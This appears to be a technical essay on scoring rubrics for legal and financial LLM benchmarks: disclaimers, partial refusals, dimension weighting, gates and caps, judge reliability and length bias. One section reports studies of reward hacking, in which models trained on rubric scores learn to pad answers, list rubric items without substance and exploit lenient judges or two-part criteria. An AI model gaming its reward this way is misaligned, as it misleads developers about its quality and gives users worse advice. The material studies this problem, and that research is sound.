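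The stronger disclaimer could appear in any advertisement for a successful fund, so the experiment supports clearer wording but doesn't show that a warning tailored to one person would work better. It also tested advertisements, and people may read a chatbot's answer to their own question more carefully.

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers disclosed the conflict of interest, they gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A model isn't paid for its advice, but a rubric could create a similar problem if points for a disclaimer offset points lost for bad advice.

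Regulators don't always insist on standard disclosures. According to Almazora, FINRA dropped two from its new exception for projections after receiving comments. One would have said whether the figures were net of fees, and the other why results might differ from the projection. Firms still have to give investors enough information to understand the assumptions and risks. However, FINRA also dropped an explicit requirement for a reasonable basis, so the change did more than replace standard warnings with better ones.

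A sensible compromise is to give a general disclaimer 1 point when a lay reader might misunderstand the model's role, and no points otherwise. The New Hampshire defence lawyer doesn't need to be told that the model isn't a lawyer. A response should earn points for risks in the client's plan only if it names the risk.

### Refusing part of a request

LexRubric's consensus standard on ethics divides difficult requests into three groups: potentially illegal conduct, misuse of legal procedures or loopholes, and serious ethical dilemmas. Each group needs a different response, and a good refusal offers a lawful alternative where one exists.

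The teacher's request has a lawful part and an unlawful part. Lying to a US bank to get a loan can be a federal crime, but borrowing to invest is usually legal. An expert could write:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Declines to tell the bank that the loan is for home repairs | +8 |
| Suggests asking the bank whether it allows borrowers to invest the money | +4 |
| Writes the false explanation | -10 |
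| Refuses to discuss the investment | -4 |

The last criterion prevents a model from getting full marks by refusing everything. An answer with nothing useful beyond a refusal to write the explanation would score (8 - 4) / 12 = 0.33.

The expert should be careful about reusing the LexRubric standard's reference to loopholes outside that benchmark. A criterion that rewards refusing to "exploit loopholes" could penalise good tax advice, because companies often pay advisers to find lawful ways to reduce tax. PRBench's finance criteria include a group on international corporate tax planning and optimisation. The expert should instead name the conduct, such as backdating a contract to claim a deduction.

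LexRubric probably reveals little about refusal in practice, because Chen and colleagues removed requests for illegal evasion, harmful instructions and personal data from the benchmark. That is reasonable for a public dataset, but a high Ethics & Safety score isn't good evidence that a model will refuse such requests.

### What the scores show

Ethics & Safety has the widest spread of scores among LexRubric's stronger models, and it doesn't follow the overall ranking.

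| Model | Overall (%) | Ethics & Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.21 | 42.55 |
| Qwen3-Max | 74.35 | 69.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.18 | 72.74 |
| GLM-5 | 63.28 | 22.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.19 | 54.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.22 | 27.59 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall score despite its low score on Ethics & Safety. Only 500 of LexRubric's 12,337 criteria, about 4%, belong to that dimension, so a model can do badly on it with little effect on its overall score. DeepSeek's two V4 models are within a point of each other overall but 27 points apart on Ethics & Safety.

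In PRBench's original results, the ranking on Risk & Ethical Disclosure also differed from the overall ranking. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning led the dimension by a large margin, and Mistral Medium came second. On Scale Labs' current law leaderboard, Mistral Medium scores 39.6% overall, about nine points below GPT-5.

#### Why the scores are uncertain

LexRubric has 500 Ethics & Safety criteria for 649 questions, an average of less than one per question, compared with about six for Legal Accuracy. If a question has only one Ethics & Safety criterion, the answer scores either 0% or 100% on that dimension. The published answer about the car ranked the creditors correctly but missed the caveat about checking records. If that caveat is the rubric's only positive criterion for Ethics & Safety, the answer gets 0% for the dimension. A single mistake by the judge would change that score to 100%.

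Questions without a positive Ethics & Safety criterion don't count, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many remain. Suppose there are 300, each with one yes-or-no criterion, and a model passes half of them. The 95% margin of error is then:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.057, or about 6 percentage points either way

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3-point lead over Qwen3-Max could easily be due to chance, but its 30-point lead over Kimi K2.6 almost certainly isn't. The margin of error for the 11 exam criteria works out to about 30 points. Chen and colleagues publish confidence intervals for the overall scores but not for the dimensions.

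Even a gap that isn't due to chance can be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is especially strong in ethics and safety. It may be, but if many of the criteria resemble the one about checking records, the model may have scored higher just because it ends more of its answers with a caveat.

An expert could find out by sorting the 500 criteria into plan risks, limits of the answer, limits of the role and refusals, then calculating a separate score for each group from the existing verdicts. Some groups might be too small to score.

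## Weighting the dimensions and combining them into a score

A dimension's influence on the total depends on how many criteria it has and how much each one weighs, which is why Ethics & Safety barely affects LexRubric's overall scores. Experts choose the weights deliberately, but the number of criteria often just depends on how they happened to divide up the answer.

### Six levels of importance

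The examples below of PRBench's six levels come from the rubrics on bank liquidity and wiretapping, except for the tangent.

| Level | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Gives the formula for the bank's liquidity ratio |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Explains how to swap collateral for higher-quality assets |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Says that new trades that worsen liquidity should carry an extra charge |
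| Slightly detrimental | -1 to -3 | Goes off on a minor tangent |
| Detrimental | -4 to -7 | Mentions *State v. Gerring* |
| Critically detrimental | -8 to -10 | Lists stock pretrial defences |

Experts who choose the level first decide whether an answer would fail without a point before they decide whether the point deserves a 9 or a 10. But that decision is lost when the weights are summed, because four optional extras at +3 together outweigh any critically important criterion.

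Experts don't always keep to the ranges either. The liquidity rubric labels criteria worth +8 and +9 "Important", although that level stops at +7. This does no harm while evaluators only add up points. But if they used the levels to decide which criteria an answer must meet, there would be four required criteria going by the labels and six going by the weights.

### Where the points are in the liquidity rubric

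The rubric for the treasurer's question about early warnings and emergency steps divides its 124 points like this:

| Dimension | Criteria | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Utility | 11 | 75 | 60% |
| Process Transparency & Auditability | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| Financial Accuracy | 1 | 10 | 8% |
| Instruction Following | 1 | 10 | 8% |
| Handling Uncertainty | 1 | 7 | 6% |
| Risk & Regulatory Disclosure | 1 | 6 | 5% |

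The accuracy criterion has the highest possible weight, 10 points, while the utility criteria average 6.8. But there are eleven utility criteria, so together they count for more than seven times as much as accuracy. An answer that fails only the accuracy criterion still scores 114 / 124 = 0.92.

Whether 0.92 is a fair score depends on how the answer fails the criterion, which requires the formula for the ratio: liquid assets divided by the net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress. A bank treasurer already knows this formula, so an answer that omits it but gives a good plan is hardly worse. But an answer that inverts the formula also gets 0.92, because the rubric has no negative criteria to penalize an error more than an omission. A bank that followed that answer would see the ratio rise as its outflows grew and think its position was improving.

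An answer can also miss all four of the rubric's criteria labeled "Critically Important" and still score 84 / 124 = 0.68. For comparison, the best model in the original tests averaged 0.51 in finance.

Giving every dimension equal weight wouldn't fix this. An answer with no practical guidance would score 5 / 6 = 0.83, even though the treasurer asked for guidance. Under the actual weights it scores 49 / 124 = 0.40, which seems much closer to right. Some imbalance between dimensions is therefore desirable, as long as the question justifies it.

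A dimension's weight sometimes depends on how experts write the criteria. One utility criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps that should follow a warning. PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing suggests splitting it into four. If the expert gave each new criterion 7 points, utility would rise to 93 of 142 points and accuracy's share would fall to 7%, even though nobody had decided that accuracy matters less.

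An expert can avoid this by dividing the points first among the dimensions and then among the criteria in each. When tasks are similar enough, a benchmark can fix the shares for all of them. For most types of task, *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tests how models record transactions in digital assets, gives 25% of the score to the accounting treatment and 25% to the main account. Fixed shares would suit PRBench less well because its tasks vary more, from a plan for a bank to a question about one tax rule.

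### Scoring one dimension at a time

To score a single dimension, evaluators can apply the usual formula to its criteria alone:

dimension score = (sum of the weights of the dimension's met criteria) ÷ (sum of the dimension's positive weights)

The treasurer's answer with the upside-down ratio scores 0 / 10 = 0 for Financial Accuracy and 75 / 75 = 1 for Practical Utility. Evaluators average the results for each dimension over all the questions to get the model's score for that dimension.

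The formula is undefined when a rubric has only negative criteria for a dimension, because the positive weights it divides by add up to zero. This is more likely for a single dimension than for a whole rubric. In PRBench, every rubric has at least one positive criterion.

Akyürek and colleagues solve the problem by measuring how far an answer is from the worst possible result:

min-normalised score = (points scored - lowest possible points) ÷ (highest possible points - lowest possible points)

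The question about the software subscription had criteria worth +10, +6, +4 and -8. The highest possible result is 20, from meeting every positive criterion and avoiding the fault. The lowest is -8, from showing the fault and nothing else. The example answer got 6 points:

- Ordinary score: 6 / 20 = 0.30
- Min-normalised score: (6 + 8) / (20 + 8) = 14 / 28 = 0.50

If a dimension has only two criteria, worth -8 and -4, the lowest possible total is -12 and the highest is 0. The score is (-8 + 12) / 12 = 0.33 for an answer with only the larger fault and 1 for an answer with neither.

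Rewriting the software question's penalty as a positive "Does not" criterion also gave 0.50, because the two methods are algebraically the same. Akyürek and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the score no longer depends on whether an expert penalized a fault or rewarded its absence. A drawback is that a blank answer earns points, as it does with "Does not" criteria.

PRBench uses the ordinary formula for its headline scores and the min-normalised one for its dimensions, so readers can't compare the two directly. A model that scores 0.50 overall and 0.60 for accuracy isn't necessarily better than average at accuracy.

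#### What each method hides

For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary formula and leave a question out of a dimension's average if the question has no positive criterion in that dimension. This hides some of the worst faults from the dimension scores. Suppose a question's only Ethics & Safety criterion subtracts 10 points for advising the user to destroy evidence. A model that gives this advice loses 10 points overall, but its Ethics & Safety score doesn't change.

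The opposite problem arises when a dimension has a small reward and a large penalty. If one criterion is worth +2 and another -10, an answer that meets only the second scores -10 / 2 = -5, or -500%. It takes five perfect answers to bring the average back to zero. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but a few such answers could explain part of the wide spread in Ethics & Safety scores.

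Min-normalised scores can't fall below zero, and they include every question that has a criterion in the dimension. But they don't show how much of a score the model earned by saying something useful. A blank response gets 1 in a dimension with only penalties and 0 in a dimension with only rewards, so 0.6 can be a poor score in one dimension and a good score in another.

Evaluators could avoid both problems by reporting, for each dimension, the share of available points the model earned and the share of possible penalties it incurred. For the software answer, these would be 14 / 20 = 70% and 8 / 8 = 100%. The second figure shows that the model committed the one fault the expert had listed.

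### One mistake, five results

Suppose an answer to the treasurer inverts the ratio but meets the other 16 criteria. Its score depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the verdicts on each criterion.

| Method | Score | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 0.92 | Ranking models over many questions |
| Dependent credit: some points require a correct ratio | 0.71 | Scoring advice that a client will follow |
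| Cap: no more than 0.60 after this error | 0.60 | Ranking models when some errors are serious |
| Gate: this error fails the answer | 0 | Approving a model for use |
| Profile: no total | 0 for accuracy, 1 for the other five dimensions | Finding out what to fix |

#### Adding up

A sum uses every verdict, so it can separate two models even when neither gives a fully acceptable answer. The judge's mistakes also have a limited effect, because one wrong verdict on a 10-point criterion moves the liquidity score by only 0.08, and such mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of questions.

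The exact weights may matter less than the effort experts put into them suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were weighted and grouped, and found that no method was consistently better. A language model set the weights in that study, on a scale from 1 to 5, so the result may not hold for expert rubrics with large penalties. Still, it suggests that experts' time is better spent correcting bad criteria than debating whether a criterion deserves a 6 or a 7.

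The drawback is that strength in one dimension offsets failure in another. That is tolerable for comparing two models overall, but for a treasurer, a good list of duties doesn't make up for an inverted ratio.

#### Gates and caps

A gate makes some criteria compulsory. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) scored the same answers with and without gates. Three AI agents each completed 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants applied an average of 14.9 yes-or-no checks per task and marked each answer from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including data integrity and analytical rigor.

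The basic score weights the checks and the marks equally. In the strict version, a mark of 0 on any criterion reduces the whole score to 0. To be acceptable, an answer must have no zeros, average at least 2.5 on the five criteria and pass at least 80% of the checks.

| Result | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score (out of 100) | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
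| Strict score (out of 100) | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Answers with a zero on any criterion | 10.0% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Acceptable answers | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Under the strict score, o3's lead over Claude grows from 11 points to 23, because Claude's answers more often failed completely on one criterion. But o3 produced only 11 acceptable answers to Claude's 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The scores are most useful for comparing the agents, while a consulting firm deciding whether to send the agents' work to clients without review needs only the last row, which rules out all three.

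Gates provide little information when most answers fail, and no agent produced an acceptable answer for 45 of the 70 tasks. They also make the final result more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has five compulsory criteria and the judge wrongly fails a perfect answer on each one 5% of the time, about 23% of perfect answers will fail, assuming the mistakes are independent (1 - 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

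Code can reduce this risk where a check is mechanical. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, but code handles the gates, including the check that debits and credits balance. An accountant can't post an entry that doesn't balance, so it is reasonable to fail the answer, and code can check the arithmetic reliably.

A rubric can cap the score of a flawed answer instead of reducing it to zero. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, has gates that reduce a score to zero and lesser "blockers" that limit it to a value such as 0.60. With a cap of 0.60, the answer with the upside-down ratio drops from 0.92 to 0.60, while an answer that would have scored 0.40 keeps that score. Evaluators can still tell weak answers apart, but every capped answer that would have scored more than 0.60 receives 0.60.

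#### Credit that depends on another criterion

An expert can also withhold only the points that rest on the mistake, as in the example of the appeal schedule with the wrong deadline. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, express the rule as a formula for two scores, k and l:

credit for k = k's score if l's score is at least t, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the score that l must reach. For the treasurer, the expert might decide that three criteria depend on the ratio: the numerical warnings (10 points), the explanation of how to set them (9) and the effect of each step on the ratio (7). If the ratio is upside down, the answer loses those 26 points as well as the original 10 and scores 88 / 124 = 0.71. It keeps its points for assigning duties and naming backup lenders, which are still useful.

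The condition should be a separate criterion, such as "Does not misstate the liquidity ratio". If the three criteria depended on stating the formula, an answer that sensibly skipped it would lose 36 points.

This is the fairest method for advice, but it takes the most work, because someone has to decide which criteria depend on which. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a language model to find these dependencies. The model first sorts the criteria into core requirements, optional refinements, penalties and conditions for when a criterion applies. It then checks only plausible pairs for dependencies, so that an optional refinement can't become a prerequisite for a core requirement. An expert would still need to check the results, since one wrong dependency can remove points from many good answers.

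#### A profile without a total

Models with similar total scores can differ on a dimension that matters to a buyer. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview score 75.21% and 75.12% on LexRubric, a gap Chen and colleagues find statistically meaningless, but they score 43% and 60% on Ethics & Safety. A law firm could set a minimum of 50% for that dimension, which would rule out Kimi K2.6 despite its slightly higher total. The firm should first check what the criteria test.

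A developer looking for faults may not need a total score. Anyone who has to choose one model needs a way to weigh the dimensions, and leaving the weighting unstated doesn't make the choice neutral. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave LLM judges pairs of answers in which each answer was better on different criteria, with no rule for resolving the conflict. Six judges, with reasoning turned off, picked a winner that the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, the judge made the same unsupported choice when the answers were swapped, and in all of these it chose the answer that met more criteria.

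Counting criteria this way gives clear headings the same weight as correct law. Busy readers of a profile may also weight them equally, so benchmark developers who publish one should at least say which dimensions they consider essential.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Weaknesses in the score matter more in training, because the model writes thousands of answers and training can reinforce those that exploit a weakness.

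Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models often concentrate on the easy one regardless of the weights. Raising the weight of the harder reward helped only when the difference in weights was very large, and sometimes not even then. Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. Their experiments involved tools, mathematics and code, but a legal model could similarly improve its headings long before its knowledge of the law improves.

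*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly this can go with medical rubrics. Its coverage score adds up points on detailed criteria, much as the training reward does. Its appropriateness score uses separate criteria from physicians about whether the answer gets the main decision right. A small model, Qwen3-4B, produced these results:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
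|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When trained on the weighted sum, the model learned to write answers four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. We can see why from a test on the original model's answers, in which naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

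Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results don't show that strict gates are necessary. None of the trained models in the table matched the original on appropriateness. The loss also varied by subject, and the weighted sum improved writing.

Models also learn to satisfy the wording of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After a model was trained on medical questions with a fairly reliable judge, three stronger judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions, finding the trained model's answers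 more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

A weaker judge made things worse by giving answers credit they hadn't earned. By the end of training on medical tasks, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. The most common error, for both weak and strong training judges, was marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. PRBench and LexRubric both contain two-part criteria, which a model in training could easily exploit.

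Some developers add vetoes. Rubicon, a training system described in Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics, has more than 10,000 criteria, as well as vetoes and special rubrics to detect gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to score the model's answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the developer knows to stop training.

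A stronger judge won't catch faults that the rubric leaves out, and neither will new questions with the same kind of rubric. In the medical study, the coverage score rose even on a benchmark separate from the training set. A developer who trains a model on rubric scores therefore needs a different kind of test, such as checking each answer against a few essential points written by experts who haven't seen the training rubrics.

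## Whether the dimensions measure what they are meant to

Judges may mark a dimension almost at random, or two dimensions may measure the same thing under different names. No method of combining scores can fix either problem, but researchers can look for both in answers that people have already marked. Testing whether a high score means good advice is harder, because it requires a standard of good advice other than the rubric.

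### Do judges agree?

To choose a judge for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three language models mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion.

| Judge | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| One expert against the other | 0.589 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Akyürek and colleagues picked o4-mini because it was cheaper. Chen and colleagues report a similar result for LexRubric, where their judge matched human verdicts 79.36% of the time, with a kappa of 0.589.

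At that rate, the judge and a person would disagree on about four of the 19 criteria in an average LexRubric rubric. That is a lot for anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer is safe to use. It matters less for an average over hundreds of questions, as long as the disagreements go in both directions.

Matching a single expert is also a modest standard for a model, because one expert can be much less reliable than a panel. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

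The experts' 93.9% endorsement of PRBench's criteria measures agreement on what a good answer should do, which is easier to reach than agreement on whether a particular answer does it. For example, two lawyers can both accept that a good answer should address the client's intent and still disagree about whether a vague sentence does so.

#### One figure for every dimension

Akyürek and colleagues pooled all the grades before calculating kappa, so a single number covers both professions and all eleven dimensions. LexRubric's 79.36% likewise covers six dimensions. Judges probably agree more easily on whether an answer cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* than on whether its advice is overconfident, and a pooled figure can't show that difference.

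LexRubric's judge could look reliable overall even if it agreed poorly with people on one dimension. About 4% of the benchmark's criteria belong to Ethics & Safety. If the judge agreed with people on only half of those, which is roughly what chance would produce, the Ethics & Safety scores would be close to noise. Overall agreement would still be 79.36% if agreement on the other five dimensions were 80.6%, assuming that the human check covered the dimensions in their usual proportions.

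A benchmark that publishes a score for each dimension should therefore also publish the agreement for each one. Without it, readers can't tell whether the wide spread of Ethics & Safety scores comes from the models or from the judge.

#### Strict and lenient judges

Even a judge that agrees with human scores within a dimension can be consistently too strict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models were similar on the usual measure, correlation with the human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, but they differed widely in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points below.

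Correlation can't detect that one judge is consistently stricter than another, because subtracting 189 points from every essay leaves their order unchanged. Kappa falls when one judge is stricter, but it doesn't show which one.

For yes-or-no criteria, a judge's strictness can be measured by the share of criteria it marks as met. Suppose experts pass 55% of the Practical Utility criteria and the LLM judge passes 70%, while both pass the same share of the Legal Accuracy criteria. Every model's utility score will be too high, and readers may conclude that models are better at practical advice than at legal analysis. The models might still be ranked correctly, in which case checking the ranking would not reveal the problem.

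#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that a second LLM judge often doesn't catch the first one's errors. They compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All five judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks, including student essays and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

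Seven of the nine sets of texts used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters. In a set of chatbot replies, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human ratings.

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 verdicts in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. Taking the middle verdict of several judges didn't reliably beat the best single judge.

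Some of these "errors" are debatable. In 72 of the 84 cases, several people had rated the text, and in 62 of those they disagreed. None of the sets covers law or finance. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any benchmark where agreement between models is taken as proof that a label is correct, as it was for the labels that nobody checked in the IFRS compliance benchmark.

Human raters gave essays one of the top two levels in 36.3% of ratings, while Jev and the three LLM judges each did so in at most 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the gap arose because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good an essay has to be for a 4. They reached this explanation after seeing the errors, so it needs testing. But an expert who knows of such a convention can easily add it to the criterion, and doing so does no harm.

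### Are the dimensions separate?

If two dimensions always rise and fall together, reporting both adds little. The consulting benchmark by Asthana and colleagues allows a check, because its consultants marked 210 answers on five broad criteria, which correspond to what PRBench calls dimensions. The correlations between the marks were:

| | Analytical rigor | Relevance & focus | Execution precision | Format & deliverability |
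|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data integrity** | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| **Analytical rigor** | | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| **Relevance & focus** | | | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| **Execution precision** | | | | 0.54 |

Data integrity covers whether the facts and figures are accurate, and execution precision covers whether the calculations are right. Their scores have a correlation of 0.74, so one accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other (0.74² ≈ 0.55). This is plausible, since an agent that invents an input is unlikely to calculate the right result from it. Data integrity and format are the most independent pair, because a polished slide can contain invented numbers.

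Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria probably reflect two or three underlying factors, and say that a formal factor analysis is still to come. In a rough calculation from their published correlations, one common factor accounts for about 68% of the variation in the marks, and no other factor accounts for more than 14%. The five marks may therefore mostly measure a single general quality, with smaller differences between the criteria.

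Asthana and colleagues defend keeping all five criteria on the grounds that each contributes to whether an answer is acceptable. Of the answers that passed at least 80% of the factual checks, 12 fell short on exactly one criterion, which was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Analytical rigor and relevance were never the only problem, but Asthana and colleagues point out that both still correlate with acceptance.

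The argument is partly circular because acceptance is calculated from the same five marks, which guarantees some correlation between them. It would be stronger if a separate group of consultants had decided, without seeing the marks, which answers they would send to a client.

The same data offer better evidence that the criteria are worth keeping. Claude Opus 4.6 got a zero for data integrity on 22 of its 70 tasks but a zero for relevance on only five, while OpenAI's o3-deep-research got seven zeros on each criterion. A developer would respond to those two profiles very differently, so the criteria can still be useful for diagnosis even though they correlate strongly across all the answers.

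#### Halo or real quality?

The correlations among the five consulting criteria have two possible explanations. Answers that are good in one way may also be good in others, or a consultant who is impressed by an answer may mark it generously on everything, which is called a halo effect. The correlations can't separate these explanations because one consultant marked each answer on all five criteria and, although a second reviewed the marks, nobody marked the answers again from scratch.

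Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges shows one way to try to measure the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an essay influences its scores on separate skills. ENEM essays get a separate score for each of five skills. A statistical model predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The audit then subtracts the predicted scores from the actual ones and measures halo as the correlation between the differences for different skills.

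Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. One such case means little. But if the judge's grammar and argument scores tend to be both above or both below the predictions across hundreds of essays, one impression is probably influencing both scores.

The judges' raw correlations between skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the correlations averaged only 0.26 after removing the effect of real quality. A raw correlation like the consulting benchmark's 0.74 is therefore not evidence of a halo effect by itself.

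The audit also shows how fragile these measurements are. Sunkavalli first compared the judges' leftover correlations on Brazilian essays with those of trained human raters on American ones, and the judges seemed to have at least as much halo. Then the judges scored the same American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| Set of American essays | LLM judges (median) | Two trained raters |
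|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the calculation now included the judges. Sunkavalli regards the question of who shows more halo as unresolved. Comparing halo figures from two studies also makes little sense if they used different essays or calculations.

When six inexpensive judges scored each skill in a separate request instead of all five at once, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. PRBench and LexRubric go further by having the judge consider one criterion at a time. This should limit halo but can't remove it, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and may score a confident, well-organised answer generously on every criterion.

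The consulting benchmark could run a similar test with people by having one consultant mark each answer for data integrity and another mark it for execution precision. If the correlation fell well below 0.74, halo would be a likely reason for the difference. Ordinary disagreement between the consultants would also lower the correlation, so two consultants would need to mark some answers on the same criterion to measure that disagreement.

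### Do rubric scores match what lawyers prefer?

Reliable, separate dimensions could still miss what makes legal work good. Yang and colleagues tested this in JudgmentBench by creating answers of different quality and checking whether rubrics ranked them correctly.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, such as revising an indemnity clause or finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. It wrote at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set the level for six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

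Fifty-one lawyers then assessed the answers. On some tasks they scored three answers with Harvey's rubric. On others they saw the answers two at a time and chose the better one (pairwise comparison). No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favour the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
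| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Both rows describe the same judgments, but the first combines those of all the lawyers who assessed a task before ranking the three levels. The first row looks very bad for rubrics, given that a rank correlation of 1 means the intended order and 0 means no relationship. The second row, where guessing would give 50%, looks much less bad.

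Combining judgments turns a small advantage into a large one. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each lawyer independently picks the intended answer 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. The 0.908 is therefore relevant to a benchmark that can pay for 17 lawyers per comparison, while the 66.9% is more relevant to a firm that asks one lawyer.

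#### How much of the preference is length?

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer that was supposed to be better was also longer. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have picked the supposedly better one more often than any lawyer in the study did.

Yang and colleagues followed this up with 12 of the original lawyers. They kept the excellent answers but had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer than the excellent ones. In 300 repeated comparisons, the lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

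To estimate how much of the preference was due to length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the original advantage over guessing was therefore associated with length. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

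That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and length may have helped the rubric scores too, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. A preference for length is also not necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. But the pairwise advantage that remains in this experiment is much smaller than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests.

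#### Were the levels real?

A model told to write an "intermediate" answer may not make the mistakes that a mediocre lawyer would. The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real work is usually uneven. For example, a memo can be thorough but unclear, and a rubric might capture that better than a quick comparison would.

Yang and colleagues checked the second concern by generating answers whose levels differed across dimensions, such as excellent precision with intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4, as the judge, picked the answer with the higher average level 58% of the time in pairwise comparisons and 45% of the time with rubrics. The gap between the two methods remained, but no lawyers took part in this test.

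The most experienced lawyers' choices give another reason for doubt. In pairwise comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years' experience favoured the answer intended to be better 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers don't value the extra analysis that the "excellent" prompt produced.

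#### Were the rubrics good enough?

Legal experts had written and reviewed the BigLaw Bench rubrics. The LexRubric team tested whether its draft rubrics separated strong answers from weak ones, but Yang and colleagues don't report that anyone had done the same for BigLaw Bench.

The rubrics also range from 2 to 26 criteria, and a rubric with two criteria can't do much to separate three levels of quality. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer earned more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

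Penalties caused a separate problem for the LLM judge. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points but also deducted more:

| Intended level | Points earned | Points deducted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
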